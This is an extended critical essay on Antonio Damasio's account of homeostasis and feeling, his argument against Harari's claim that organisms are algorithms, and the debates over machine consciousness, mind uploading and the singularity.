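# Antonio Damasio's The Strange Order of Things: homeostasis, feeling and the claim that organisms are algorithms

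## Homeostasis, feeling and the origin of culture

*The Strange Order of Things* (2018) is a book by Antonio Damasio, a Portuguese neuroscientist who directs the Brain and Creativity Institute at the University of Southern California. Damasio became known for *Descartes' Error* (1994), in which he argued that nobody can understand the human mind without emotion and feeling, or understand those without the living body. In the later book, he traces this idea back to the beginning of life. He argues that homeostasis, the regulation that keeps living things alive, gave rise to feeling, and that feeling then moved people to invent medicine, morality, religion and government. He also concludes from this biology that organisms are not algorithms (lists of steps that produce a given result).

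### Homeostasis as more than balance

Homeostasis is traditionally defined as an organism's ability to automatically keep its chemistry and physiology within a range compatible with survival. Blood sugar is the standard example. When it rises too high, the pancreas releases insulin, which brings it back into range without the person noticing. In *Why Your Biology Runs on Feelings*, an extract from the book, Damasio accepts this account but calls it too narrow for humans and many other animals.

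Damasio first objects to the word "balance". He says in Nautilus' *Antonio Damasio Tells Us Why Pain Is Necessary* (2018) that a body in true equilibrium would have no thermal differences left in it and would be dead. On the Mindscape podcast, he told the physicist Sean Carroll that homeostasis is more like a juggler, who has to keep moving to keep the balls up and who will soon drop the rest after dropping one. Homeostasis also covers a range of states that permit life, some of them excellent, some mediocre and some close to death. In her review of the book, the novelist Siri Hustvedt highlighted this move from a "neutral" or "balanced" state to something more dynamic. Even The Marginalian's admiring essay *An Evolutionary Anatomy of Affect* still describes homeostasis as a "delicate balance". Physiologists do not think that a living body is at thermodynamic equilibrium, and the traditional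 definition already includes a range, so Damasio is correcting the popular idea more than the science.

The other, more important change is Damasio's claim that homeostasis also secures the future by building up a surplus. A person with barely enough energy reserves who catches flu can easily die, because the illness burns energy quickly, while a better-fed person would survive. Damasio told Nautilus that this is one reason bodies accumulate fat. Hunger does not stop as soon as a body has met its present needs. Damasio writes that homeostasis keeps life within a range "conducive to flourishing", and not merely to survival, in a phrase quoted in New York Journal of Books' review, *The Strange Order of Things*.

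Carroll called this forward-looking part "almost teleological", meaning that it makes the body sound as if it had a purpose. Damasio answered that it is a sort of prediction that the body makes without any explicit knowledge. That seems right for fat stores, and natural selection explains them without any purpose, because animals that stored energy outlived those that didn't. But flourishing, unlike glucose, has no agreed range that a doctor can measure it against, and this vagueness becomes a problem later, when Damasio applies the word "homeostasis" to whole societies.

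### Emotion, feeling and valence

Damasio distinguishes emotions from feelings, though most people use the two words interchangeably. An emotion, such as fear or anger, is a set of bodily actions, which he calls an action program: muscles tense, glands release molecules, and the animal flees or attacks. A feeling is the mental experience of those actions, or of the body's underlying state. Damasio told Carroll that someone who says "I'm happy" could be describing either the state of their metabolism and muscles or an experience. The actions come before the feeling, both in evolution and in each individual case.

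Damasio describes the order of events after a wound. Blood vessels near the cut widen, and white blood cells gather to fight infection and clear debris. An ancient molecule called proenkephalin splits into two compounds, one that attacks bacteria and an opioid that numbs the area. The person flinches. These responses are all actions, and simple organisms without nerves perform some of them too, such as recoiling when something damages them. In a creature with a nervous system, the nerves also map all these changes, and pain is the experience built on that map. Damasio suspects that organisms without a nervous system have the defensive actions but no pain.

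Some feelings arise without an emotion to trigger them. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, call these homeostatic feelings and give hunger, thirst and well-being as examples. (Interoception is the nervous system's sensing of the body's interior.) Homeostatic feelings occur when the body departs significantly from its physiological norm, for better or worse.

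Every feeling also has a valence, a good or bad quality that tracks how well the regulation of life is going. In the book's opening chapter, which the bookseller AbeBooks reprints, Damasio therefore writes that "feelings are the mental expressions of homeostasis". He calls the match between pleasant feeling and good regulation a verified fact, because sadness sets off stress hormones that damage blood vessels and muscle, and physical disease can release dynorphin, a molecule that lowers mood. This evidence supports a strong tendency, but "verified fact" is too strong, since heroin feels wonderful even to a person it is killing and many early cancers cause no feeling.

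It is harder to explain why regulation should feel like anything, since the pancreas regulates without feeling. Damasio argues that feelings capture an organism's attention and make it act on the outside world, by finding food or avoiding whatever caused the pain, and that organisms with feelings therefore lived longer. Singer and Damasio add that hunger could not guide behaviour in this way if the organism were not conscious of it. The reviewer of the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* points out that LeDoux describes much the same loops between organs, brainstem and forebrain as Damasio does, but gives feelings no role in them. The reviewer considers this a gap in LeDoux's account. It is just as much a problem for Damasio, because if the whole circuit can be described without mentioning hunger, then hunger's usefulness shows only that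 the signal must reach whatever controls behaviour, not that the animal must also feel it.

Carroll pressed Damasio on a version of this, asking why physical processes come with inner experience at all. The philosopher David Chalmers named this the hard problem of consciousness. Damasio joked that the problem deserved no more than the two pages the book gives it, then took the joke back and said that consciousness and feeling began together because it was useful for organisms to know how their lives were going. His answer explains why evolution would keep experience once it existed, but explains less about how it came to exist.

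Damasio has since become surer of the link. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he cites patients who had completely lost consciousness and who all had damage to the brainstem, which receives signals from the heart, lungs and gut. He says large injuries to the cerebral cortex impair consciousness, but not in the same way. The finding fits both his theory and rival ones, because the brainstem also contains the systems that keep the rest of the brain awake, and destroying those would end consciousness wherever it arises.

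### The strange order

The title refers to a sequence that Damasio thinks most people have backwards, because they assume that clever social behaviour must come from a brain. The opening chapter says life is 3.8 billion years old, but Damasio told Carroll that nervous systems have existed for perhaps 500 million years. *The messy biological basis of culture*, Woolfson's review for *Nature*, gives about 600 million. By either figure, life existed without nerve cells for at least five-sixths of its history.

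In Damasio's account, single cells without a nucleus came first, then cells with one, then bodies of many cells, then hormones, immune defences and circulation. A molecule released at one point in a tiny body soon drifts everywhere and can coordinate the parts, but this doesn't work in a large body, so nervous systems began as a way to coordinate them. One of their first jobs was moving food along the gut, which is why Damasio finds it comical to call the gut the second brain. Nervous systems started to make maps only later. Maps of the outside world led to sight and hearing, and maps of the body's interior led to feeling. According to the New York Journal of Books reviewer, Damasio also places the homeostatic imperative before genes, which reverses a common view of how life started.

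Damasio's main example is bacteria, which live alone when food is plentiful but group together when it runs short or something threatens them. These groups can form a defensive wall that shields them from antibiotics. Woolfson adds that bacteria recognise kin by the molecules they produce and seem to snub "cheaters" that break the group's norms. According to Woolfson, Damasio sees such behaviour as a precursor of "moral attitude".

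In *The Biological Origins Of Culture*, Gardels asks Damasio whether bacteria know what they are doing, and Damasio says they do not. Damasio and Damasio (2024) take the same position in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*. They argue that bacteria and plants sense and respond intelligently but cannot represent their own situation, so they have no access to the knowledge they act on. Arthur Reber and František Baluška disagree and credit all cells with some consciousness. The Damasios reply that nothing in that proposal would produce the inner images that feeling requires.

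Bacteria show that organisms can cooperate and police cheats without thought. It is less clear that human cooperation descends from theirs, because cooperation is useful in many settings and bacteria, ants and people could each have developed it separately. Showing descent requires a shared mechanism. Damasio has a candidate for pain, since the molecules and immune responses at a wound are older than nerves and still contribute to the feeling. For morality, he offers a resemblance in behaviour, which is much weaker evidence.

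### From feeling to culture

Damasio says people usually attribute the origin of culture to intelligence, language and our intensely social nature. He agrees that all of these were necessary, but they don't explain what motivated people to create culture. In the opening chapter, he attributes that motivation to feelings, which he says act as the "motives, monitors, and negotiators" of human culture.

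Damasio uses medicine to show how feeling acts as a motive, monitor and negotiator. He argues that medicine began because patients were in pain and the people around them felt compassion, not as an intellectual puzzle, although inventing treatments still takes reason and knowledge. Feeling also serves as a monitor, because a treatment's success is partly a matter of whether the patient feels better. Discomfort in the dentist's chair, for example, drove the search for better anaesthetics. As a negotiator, feeling helps to settle the adjustments among everyone involved, including drug companies, whose pursuit of profit Damasio traces to greed and to desires for advancement and prestige.

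Damasio also applies homeostasis to morality. He told Nautilus that the Ten Commandments are "representative of homeostasis" because they tell people not to kill, steal or lie. People know suffering from experience, see that others suffer too, and make rules to prevent some of it. Government extends the idea to larger groups. Gardels suggested that the American founders had built something like homeostasis into their checks and balances, and Damasio agreed that governance has "precisely the same goal" as the regulation of a body, which is to meet present needs and keep enough in reserve to survive shocks. In his view, homeostasis has an automatic level and a deliberate one, guided by feeling and reason, that includes cultural institutions. He denies that this reduces culture to biology, saying that cultures have their own histories and that he aims to connect them with life.

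Damasio's most ambitious case is Soviet communism. Marx saw a society in which some suffered too much and others profited too much, and proposed a more equal one. Damasio calls this proposal "obviously homeostatic". In Russia it led to one of the worst tragedies in history. The system fell after about 70 years, which he also calls a "homeostatic correction". He argues that cultural selection removed a failed social arrangement, just as genetic selection removes bodily mechanisms that promote illness.

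### Can any outcome count against the thesis?

Damasio explains both the rise and the collapse of communism by homeostasis. It is hard to see what course of Russian history would have contradicted the theory. If the Soviet Union had lasted, one could have said that it met its people's needs or, since Damasio sets no time limit, that the correction was still to come. The passage on medicine has the same problem. Damasio attributes the intense effort to cure cancer to feelings, and the weaker Western effort against malaria in Africa to "motivating and inhibiting feelings".

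Carroll raised the problem with Damasio. He asked whether the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule something out, would worry that Damasio's theory "can explain everything", given that religion comforts people and also starts wars. Damasio said that more precision was possible, then changed the subject to the confusion between positive emotions such as compassion and negative ones such as anger. He came closer to answering in the 2018 Nautilus interview. He argued there that religious violence does not disprove the "homeostatic intent" of religions, because good recommendations, such as Christ's preaching of compassion and forgiveness, do not always produce good results.

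This is a reasonable defence of religion's founders, but it creates a problem for the theory because it changes what "homeostatic" means. A bacterium's behaviour counts as homeostatic because it has the effect of keeping the cell alive, whereas a religion now counts because of what its founders intended, whatever its effect. Damasio could reply that bacteria have intentions too, and he did tell Carroll that they have purposes "not expressed in the way your intentions or mine are". But "intention" would then cover both a molecule crossing a membrane and the Sermon on the Mount, and the supposed continuity between them would be mostly a matter of shared vocabulary.

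The thesis would be easier to test as separate claims. One is that people invent institutions to reduce suffering, both their own and their community's. Institutions designed to profit from others' suffering, such as plantation slavery, count against this claim unless greed is also a homeostatic motive. Damasio comes close to saying that it is in the passage on drug companies. Another claim is that cultural selection removes arrangements that make life worse. Testing it would require specifying whose life and over what period, because slavery lasted for millennia and a regime can preserve itself at the expense of the people living under it.

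The part of Damasio's account of culture that survives is the modest claim that feelings supply motives and that an explanation based on intellect alone leaves something out. The case against treating organisms as algorithms does not depend on any stronger claim from the cultural half of the book. It rests on what he says about cells, bodies and feeling, so his remarks about the Soviet Union neither strengthen nor weaken it.

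## The argument that organisms are not algorithms

Damasio is responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book *Homo Deus* helped popularise the slogan "organisms are algorithms". Harari uses the slogan to argue that computers could become better than people at almost everything. Damasio accepts more of this than his tone suggests, but he denies that a computer following the same steps as a living body would feel anything.

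### Harari's argument in three steps

Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from *Homo Deus*, sets out the argument like this:

1. Organisms are algorithms. Every animal, humans included, is an assemblage of organic algorithms that natural selection has shaped over millions of years.
2. The material of a calculator makes no difference to its calculations. Two beads plus two beads equals four beads on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
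3. So nothing that organic algorithms do should stay out of reach of non-organic ones, which may even do it better.

The idea in the second step, that a process gives the same result whatever material it runs in, is called substrate independence. The abacus shows this is true of sums. Whether it is true of everything an organism does depends on the first step. If pain, for example, is not a calculation, a fact about calculators doesn't settle whether a machine could feel it.

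Harari does little to support the first step. In *The Religion of Data*, another extract from the book, he tells readers that they may not agree with it but should know that it is "current scientific dogma". He even ends the book by asking whether organisms are just algorithms. The reviewer for Public Discourse (2018) complains that Harari gives no serious reason to doubt the supposed consensus, so it is hard to see why he treats the question as open.

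Harari's conclusion is also limited mainly to jobs. He thinks it would be immensely difficult to build a robotic hunter-gatherer, which would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms and bandage wounds. A taxi driver or a cardiologist is easier to replace, because a machine need only outperform people at the few abilities the job requires. He calls these machines "non-conscious algorithms", and his prediction does not depend on their being able to feel.

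### What Damasio accepts and what he denies

Damasio first replied in "We Must Not Accept an Algorithmic Account of Human Life", a 2016 HuffPost essay, after Harari told an interviewer that the algorithm would be the most influential idea of the next 50 years. Damasio didn't blame Harari for voicing a view already popular in science and technology, but he called the view "in the very least, misleading and in strict terms, false".

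Damasio returned to the subject in a chapter of the book called "Medicine, Immortality, and Algorithms". He calls Harari's ideas "not scientifically sound" in both the essay and the book, and Lent (2018), in *Yuval Harari*, quotes him as adding in the book that Harari's conclusions are "certainly wrong". In the essay, Damasio had already objected that the word "algorithm" implies independence from substrate and context. In the book, as quoted by Hustvedt (2018), in *Antonio Damasio, Feeling, and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he adds "inflexibility, and predictability" to these implications.

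The essay contains four different claims about organisms and algorithms, and Damasio treats each differently:

- *Organisms use algorithms.* Damasio accepts this. The genetic code, for instance, helps organisms to build other organisms and guides their development.
- *Organisms are algorithms.* He denies this. An algorithm is a recipe, and an organism is what results from using it, just as a cake is not its own recipe.
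- *An algorithm can describe everything an organism does.* He half concedes this. Someone could expand the algorithm to capture a system "at an arbitrary level of detail", but he asks what advantage the word would then have.
- *The same algorithm would produce feeling in any material.* He denies this. "Substrates count," he writes.

Damasio is right that organisms aren't literally algorithms, but this barely weakens Harari's argument. Harari could say that organisms *run* algorithms without changing the rest of his argument. Damasio also concedes too little when he asks what a complete algorithmic description would add. A doctor can use a good model of how the body controls glucose to choose a dose without thinking that the patient is a model. But such a description can't show that a computer running it would feel hungry or ill, so the claim about feeling is the one that matters.

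Damasio also says there is "plenty of evidence" that artificial organisms can operate intelligently and even surpass human intelligence. Harari's prediction about jobs depends only on this, so that part of his conclusion still holds, and it looks stronger now than it did in 2016. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) describes "staggering advances in mathematics" by AI within a few weeks.

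### Living chemistry and the insulin pump

Damasio thinks the material matters mainly because living material can die. In the essay he describes every cell in the body as a "vulnerable living entity made of proteins, lipids and sugars". He told Nautilus in 2018 that computers are made of durable materials, while a living system keeps going "against all odds" and can fall apart after a tiny malfunction. In his theory, a feeling is good or bad because the regulation of life is going well or badly, so a machine with no life to regulate would have nothing for a feeling to be about.

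An automatic insulin pump helps to show where Harari is right and where Damasio is, though neither of them uses this example. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system has destroyed the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it. The program does work that the pancreas used to do, and it would give the same dose on any suitable chip. So far, this fits Harari's point about the abacus.

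But the rule produces only a number. Lowering the wearer's blood sugar also takes insulin, a particular molecule that no calculation can replace. The pump has nothing at stake, either. If it delivers far too much insulin, the wearer may die while the pump carries on measuring. Harari makes a similar point about thermostats in his lecture *The Politics of Consciousness*. A thermostat detects that a room is too hot and switches on the cooling, but it doesn't suffer from the heat.

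The insulin pump can't prove Damasio's case. The pancreas doesn't feel anything either, so silicon can't be the whole reason the pump has no feelings. A fairer test would be a machine that regulated its own survival, which is why Damasio later took an interest in robots with vulnerable bodies. Vulnerability still wouldn't be enough, because plants are alive and can die, and Damasio doesn't think they feel. In his view, feeling requires both living chemistry and a nervous system.

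His evidence for this combination is that nobody has found feeling without it. In the essay, he writes that there is "no evidence to date" of artificial organisms generating feelings without a living substrate. That was fair in 2016, but nobody had then built a machine that regulated itself in anything like the way an animal does, so we would expect to find no feeling machines whether or not Damasio was right. He seems to recognise this, because he adds that it is well worth investigating whether certain designs could simulate feelings.

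### Two registers of mind

Damasio also argues that only part of the mind resembles a computer. In an interview quoted by Gardels in *Human Intelligence Can’t Be Transferred To Machines*, he says that "our minds operate in two registers". The first handles perception, movement, memory, reasoning and language. It must be precise and relies on signals across synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. The second handles emotions and feelings, which represent the state of the living body, and "does not lend itself easily to a computational account".

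Damasio gave Nautilus a physiological reason for the difference. In the 1940s and 1950s, Warren McCulloch and other pioneers of computational neuroscience realised that they could describe neurons with ones and zeroes, because a neuron is either active or inactive. Damasio thinks this approach explains a good deal of language and high-level reasoning. But the systems that regulate mood and mental energy depend more on non-synaptic messaging, such as chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue. These signals vary by degree and are less all-or-nothing than a neuron's firing.

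This is a good reason not to picture feeling as a set of switches, but it doesn't put feeling beyond the reach of an algorithm. Computers routinely handle smoothly varying quantities, such as the glucose level the insulin pump reads or the movement of air in a weather forecast. Damasio would need to name a chemical process that no program could approximate closely enough, and he doesn't. He could reply that calculating a process is different from undergoing it, but that repeats the argument about living chemistry, which would hold even if every signal in the body were a one or a zero.

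### Impulses, learning and dignity

Damasio also appeals to human freedom. Erraticus (2021) quotes Harari as saying that the algorithms that make up a human "are not free", because genes and environment shape them and they decide either deterministically or at random. Damasio thinks people can act against their natural impulses, within limits. He describes the history of human cultures as largely a story of resistance to "native algorithms" through inventions that those algorithms did not predict.

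Someone who fasts for religious reasons is resisting an inborn drive to eat. This ability to resist impulses counts against the idea that inborn programs fix everything people do, but Harari gives the environment a role as well. He thinks of a person as a bundle of algorithms that often conflict, so a rule learned from a religion may simply override hunger. Damasio anticipates this reply and asks what the word "algorithm" would still add. By then he has moved from calling the theory false to calling it uninformative.

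The charge of "inflexibility, and predictability" is no more successful. It fits a recipe, but many programs now learn. In the interview *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, Harari describes programs that search huge amounts of data and allegedly find patterns that people can't. A company that rejects a job applicant on such a program's recommendation may be unable to explain the decision. The learning rule can stay fixed while the program's behaviour changes with the data, much as a person's behaviour changes with experience.

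Damasio also has a moral worry. He writes in the essay that without suffering and flourishing there is "no natural grounding" for the conclusion that human beings deserve dignity, and he fears that a demeaning account of humanity will lead good people to reject science. Harari sees some of the same danger, writing that a future in which unemployable people spend their days in virtual worlds would deal a "mortal blow" to the liberal belief that human life is sacred.

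None of this makes the theory false, just as humans are related to apes even though many Victorians found the idea degrading. Damasio has a stronger argument if he says that people suffer and that any account of humans that omits suffering is incomplete. That is a good objection to someone who thinks of humans only as problem-solvers, but not to someone who thinks that the right algorithm would itself suffer.

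### The brainstem evidence

More recently, Damasio has relied on neurology, particularly on patients who lost consciousness after brainstem damage. He told Nautilus in September 2026 that such a patient may still have a mind, but one that doesn't belong to any particular person. His friend Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, used to tell him that consciousness must come from the cortex because that was the "most distinguished part of biology". Damasio thinks these patients prove Crick wrong, because damage to the cortex doesn't have the same effect.

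If Damasio is right about the patients, human consciousness needs a working brainstem, but it doesn't follow that the brainstem has to be made of living cells. People die without a working heart and lungs, yet a heart-lung machine can keep them alive during surgery. To test whether the material matters, surgeons would have to replace a damaged brainstem with an artificial one that handled the same signals and see whether consciousness returned. Nobody has come close to doing this. Until someone does, the evidence supports Damasio against people who locate consciousness in the cortex, but it does not settle his disagreement with Harari.

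### Solms: homeostasis may itself be an algorithm

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms thinks that Damasio's own theory could lead to the conclusion Damasio rejects. Solms's review of the book, which appears on the 2018 page *Antonio Damasio, MD, presents free opening night lecture*, is otherwise full of praise. He calls the book "indispensable reading" and agrees that feelings tell an organism how far it has strayed from the state it needs to be in. Near the end, however, he writes that Damasio's scientific revolution "might go further than he intends", and compares him to Einstein, who unintentionally helped to bring about quantum mechanics.

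Solms reads Damasio as showing that consciousness *is* homeostasis. An organism works to return to its preferred states, which Solms calls settling points, and feeling registers how far it has drifted from them and in which direction. To Solms, the "maps" and "images" in Damasio's theory are probabilistic models of the world and the body's interior rather than pictures, and being conscious of them is only registering what they mean for the organism's existence under current conditions. This description doesn't seem to require a particular chemistry. Solms concludes that scientists may now be able to "reduce the function of consciousness to an algorithm". He knows that Damasio rejects this conclusion, and says he hopes Damasio is right but is not sure.

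Damasio could reply that an insulin pump measures and corrects changes in glucose, yet nobody thinks it feels unwell. But this answers only a crude version of the objection. Solms is talking about an organism that registers what its condition means for its *own* existence, whereas the pump keeps someone else alive. If engineers built a machine that had to keep itself going and modelled its own chances of doing so, Damasio would have to explain why it still lacked feeling. He could say that the machine isn't made of living cells, but Solms is asking why that should matter.

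Solms's argument still has a gap, because he moves from consciousness to the *function* of consciousness. An algorithm might do everything that feeling does for an animal without feeling anything. But Damasio can't easily make this objection, because he explains feeling by its usefulness in regulating life. If that usefulness is the whole explanation, a machine that gained the same benefits in the same way would be a strong candidate for having feelings.

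### Seth and the computationalists

Other scientists have tried to say more exactly what life contributes. The best-known recent attempt is by Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Like Damasio, Seth accepts that AI systems are arguably already intelligent. But he is more cautious about the future, and concludes in a longer academic paper (Seth, 2025) that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like.

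Seth's candidate for the missing ingredient is autopoiesis, in which a system continually regenerates its own material parts and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings, as a cell does but a laptop doesn't. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in The Splintered Mind's *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026) that any such argument has to show both that ordinary AI systems can't have the property and that consciousness requires it.

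Schwitzgebel doubts both in this case. He imagines a solar-powered robot that checks itself for defects, orders snap-together components and rebuilds its own parts. Seth answers that this robot depends on ready-made components, and that a robot able to make its own from generic materials would be "considerably closer to a living system" than any existing machine. Schwitzgebel replies that humans also get some amino acids and vitamins ready-made from their food, so the difference is one of degree. It is harder to explain why consciousness should need self-regeneration at all. Seth draws on theories in which the brain constantly predicts its inputs and living things resist disorder, but Schwitzgebel finds this highly speculative.

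Damasio's theory meets the second requirement better than Seth's, at least for feeling. If feelings are reports on how well a life is going, something without a life would have none. But Damasio does no better than Seth at showing that only cells can have a life in the relevant sense, which is where Damasio and Harari disagree.

Computationalists, who think that the right computation is enough for consciousness in any material, also have a reply to the objection that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet. In the online discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, one contributor answers that a simulated calculator really does add. The question is then whether feeling is more like rain or more like arithmetic. The insulin pump has something of each kind, since any chip can calculate the dose but only insulin can do the work of insulin. Damasio is confident that feeling is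 like the insulin, computationalists are equally confident that it is like the calculation, and neither side has an experiment that would settle the question.

Fleming makes a related criticism of *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026), which concludes that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious. He objects that its definition of intelligence, as performing any function at all, is so broad that no measurement of a machine could count as evidence of consciousness. He also finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness depends on overlooked details of biology while planning and imagination do not. He adds that even if scientists found such a detail, engineers might one day reproduce it in silicon.

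Damasio makes a similar distinction when he says that intellect is much less sensitive to its material than feeling is. He has some reason for it, since a feeling is about the body in a way that a proof in geometry is not. But the glucose reading on an insulin pump is also about the body, so being about the body isn't enough to make a signal a feeling, nor does it require the signal to travel through living tissue.

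### Harari's later position

Harari does not seem to have answered Damasio directly, but he has discussed the same question since. In Future of Life Institute's *On Consciousness, Morality, Effective Altruism & Myth* (2019), the physicist Max Tegmark told him that it makes no difference whether a carbon atom or a silicon atom processes the information, and called the opposite view "carbon chauvinism". Harari said he wasn't sure he completely agreed. His hunch was that non-organic consciousness is possible, but he thought something about organic biochemistry might be essential. He also doubted that anyone knows whether consciousness is just information processing.

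This is very different from claiming that "organisms are algorithms". Harari can still say that the material makes no difference to a calculation, but he no longer assumes that feeling is a calculation. In *The Politics of Consciousness* he says that computers have made immense advances in intelligence over the past 50 years and "exactly zero" in consciousness, and that they may outthink people without ever feeling anything. Damasio could agree with all of that. He differs from Harari only in being far more confident that a machine without living chemistry will never feel.

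## Mind uploading, the singularity and machines that might feel

If Damasio is right that feeling needs a living body, nobody will escape death by moving their mind into a computer. Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind out of the brain. The New Atlantis mentions two possible destinations, either a cloned human body with a new brain or a supercomputer powerful enough to emulate the original brain. Damasio and some of his reviewers call it "downloading".

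### What uploading promises

Uploading appeals most to transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome people's biological limits. The Conversation's *Could we upload a brain to a computer* describes the hoped-for result as unlimited virtual experience and, in effect, immortality, provided backups are made. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, argues that preserving a brain and uploading it later would be "a cure for death".

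The best-known advocate of mind uploading is the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil. According to TechCentral, he told a congress in 2013 that people would be able to upload their entire minds "in just over 30 years", or by the mid-2040s. Hustvedt connects Kurzweil's hopes with an early model in cognitive science that treated the brain as hardware and the mind as its software. She writes that many AI researchers have since abandoned this model, but that it still influences people who expect to download themselves. If the model is right, a computer with a detailed enough copy of the software could run the person. This assumes substrate independence for feelings as well as calculations.

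### The body that the scan leaves out

Damasio's objection in *The Strange Order of Things* goes roughly like this:

1. Human minds arise from a brain and a body working together.
2. A brain scan records the brain and leaves out the body.
3. So whatever a computer made of the scan, it would not be the person's mental experience.

Hustvedt quotes Damasio as saying that the hope of downloading a mind reveals "a limited notion of what life really is". He adds that people who support the idea don't understand the conditions under which real people construct mental experiences. He also asks how the body is supposed to be downloaded.

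The argument depends mostly on the claim that brain and body make minds together. Damasio told Gardels that nervous systems make minds in cooperation with much older systems, including metabolism, hormones, immunity and circulation. He used to argue about this with Francis Crick, who held that a person's thoughts and feelings are nothing but neurons. Damasio told Nautilus in 2018 that Crick's view was "a big mistake", because neurons alone cannot produce feelings.

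He has some physiological evidence for this. According to HSE University's *What Can Make Robots More Human-like?*, a summary of one of his lectures, the nerve fibres that carry sights and sounds are fully insulated, while those that carry signals from the body's interior are bare, so their signals leak into one another and the chemistry around them can alter what they carry. These routes also lack the barrier that keeps most of the blood's contents away from the brain. A perfect wiring diagram of someone's neurons would therefore omit a good deal of what shapes their feelings from moment to moment, such as the hormones in their blood.

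Damasio returned to the objection in *Feeling & Knowing* (2021), where, Undark (2021) reports, he says that uploading your consciousness would be like experiencing a meal by reading a recipe rather than by eating it. The comparison develops an idea from his 2016 HuffPost essay, which calls algorithms "recipes" but doesn't mention a meal. Hustvedt's account of the 2018 argument doesn't mention one either.

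The recipe comparison works well against the view that a stored scan is already a person, because a stored file, like an unused recipe, produces nothing. But advocates of uploading plan to run the file, which they would say is more like cooking than reading. Damasio would answer that a computer can only simulate the cooking. He may be right, but the comparison doesn't settle whether a running program could produce a real feeling, which is the point they disagree about.

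### Emulating the body as well

Advocates of uploading can accept that minds need bodies and propose copying the body too. Salvo quotes Kurzweil as forecasting a "human body version 2.0", with virtual bodies in realistic virtual environments and physical ones built by nanotechnology. So leaving out the body is a flaw in a particular plan that a more ambitious one could correct.

A virtual body that looks right and can walk on a virtual beach wouldn't be enough, because Damasio mostly means the parts of the body we never see, including its hormones, immune cells and digestive system. That body may not even be entirely human. Gardels points out that the microbes living in and on a person carry as many as 20 million genes, compared with roughly 20,000 in the human genome, and that gut bacteria in mice produce serotonin, which helps regulate emotion.

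Perhaps the copy needn't include all of this. People with artificial hearts still feel hungry and afraid, and people on dialysis still feel thirsty. In these cases the mind seems to need something that does the organ's job, but not necessarily a living organ. An uploader could try to work out which bodily signals matter to feeling and emulate only those. But these patients still have living brains and mostly living bodies, so their cases don't show that everything could be replaced at once.

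If an emulation included every relevant signal, Damasio could no longer object that the body was missing. He would have to say that a living body is necessary and that an emulated one isn't living. This is his earlier claim that "substrates count", and the uploading argument adds no new support for it. The argument does show that scanning a brain, which is how most people imagine uploading, would copy too little.

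### Replacing neurons one at a time

David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the hard problem of consciousness, has a thought experiment that is more difficult for Damasio to answer. Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals as before, so your behaviour doesn't change. The surgeons then replace the rest of your neurons one by one until your whole brain is silicon.

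Chalmers asks what would happen to your experience as surgeons gradually replaced your neurons with silicon. It might vanish when they replaced some particular neuron, but it would be odd for one cell among billions to matter so much. Or it might fade gradually. Halfway through, a pain would be faint, yet you would sincerely insist that it was as bad as ever. You would be badly wrong about your own experience without being confused in any other way. Chalmers finds it much more plausible than either of these that your experience would stay the same, in which case silicon can support it.

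The patient in this story still has a heart, a gut and a bloodstream, so Damasio can't object that the surgeons have left the body out. His better reply is that no chip could do what a neuron does. A replacement for one of the bare fibres from the gut would have to respond to leaked signals and to whatever was in the blood, as well as to the pulses that computers imitate easily. This makes the operation far harder than it seems in the story, but not impossible, and Chalmers's argument only requires it to be possible in principle.

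Damasio's own theory adds to the problem. He holds that feelings evolved because they change what animals do. If the chips took away a patient's hunger, the patient should behave differently, perhaps by forgetting to eat. But the chips, by assumption, leave behaviour unchanged. Damasio must therefore say either that such chips can't exist or that a patient can lose a feeling without losing any of its benefits. The second answer would undermine his account of why feelings evolved, so he has to bet that the chips can't exist. That is a reasonable bet about biology, but future engineers could prove it wrong.

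### Would it feel, and would it be you?

Whether an upload would feel anything is a separate question from whether it would be the same person. If a scanner copied you without harming you, you would still be in the scanner, even if the copy had a rich mental life and remembered your childhood. If you died the next day, the survival of someone very like you would be little comfort. Replacing neurons gradually avoids this difficulty because there is only one person throughout.

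Chalmers is fairly relaxed about whether a person would survive uploading, even if the process were not gradual. He has compared waking each morning to the beginning of a new person, and thinks that if this is good enough for ordinary life, waking as an upload after death would be good enough too. Many people will not find this reassuring, because a sleeper's brain keeps working all night, whereas the upload may share only information with the dead person.

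Damasio's objection is mainly about feeling. If he is right that an upload would feel nothing, someone who wanted to go on living would have little reason to care whether philosophers counted it as the same person. But the body also gives him an objection to an upload that does feel. Bess, in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, imagines a device that records all of a brain's activity over many years, so that scientists can download the whole pattern into a machine. He argues that the result might well have some sort of consciousness but, without a human body and social life, would "in no way be recognizably human".

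### The singularity is about intelligence

Kurzweil also expects a singularity, a point after which machine intelligence exceeds ours and changes society in ways we can't forecast. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who worked at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. In the early 1960s, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

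Feeling is not part of Good's definition. A singularity could therefore occur without any machine feeling anything, and people could in principle build a machine that felt but was not very intelligent. The passage Hustvedt quotes from *The Strange Order of Things* is about downloading and gives no reason to doubt that machines will outthink people. Damasio had already accepted in 2016 that they might.

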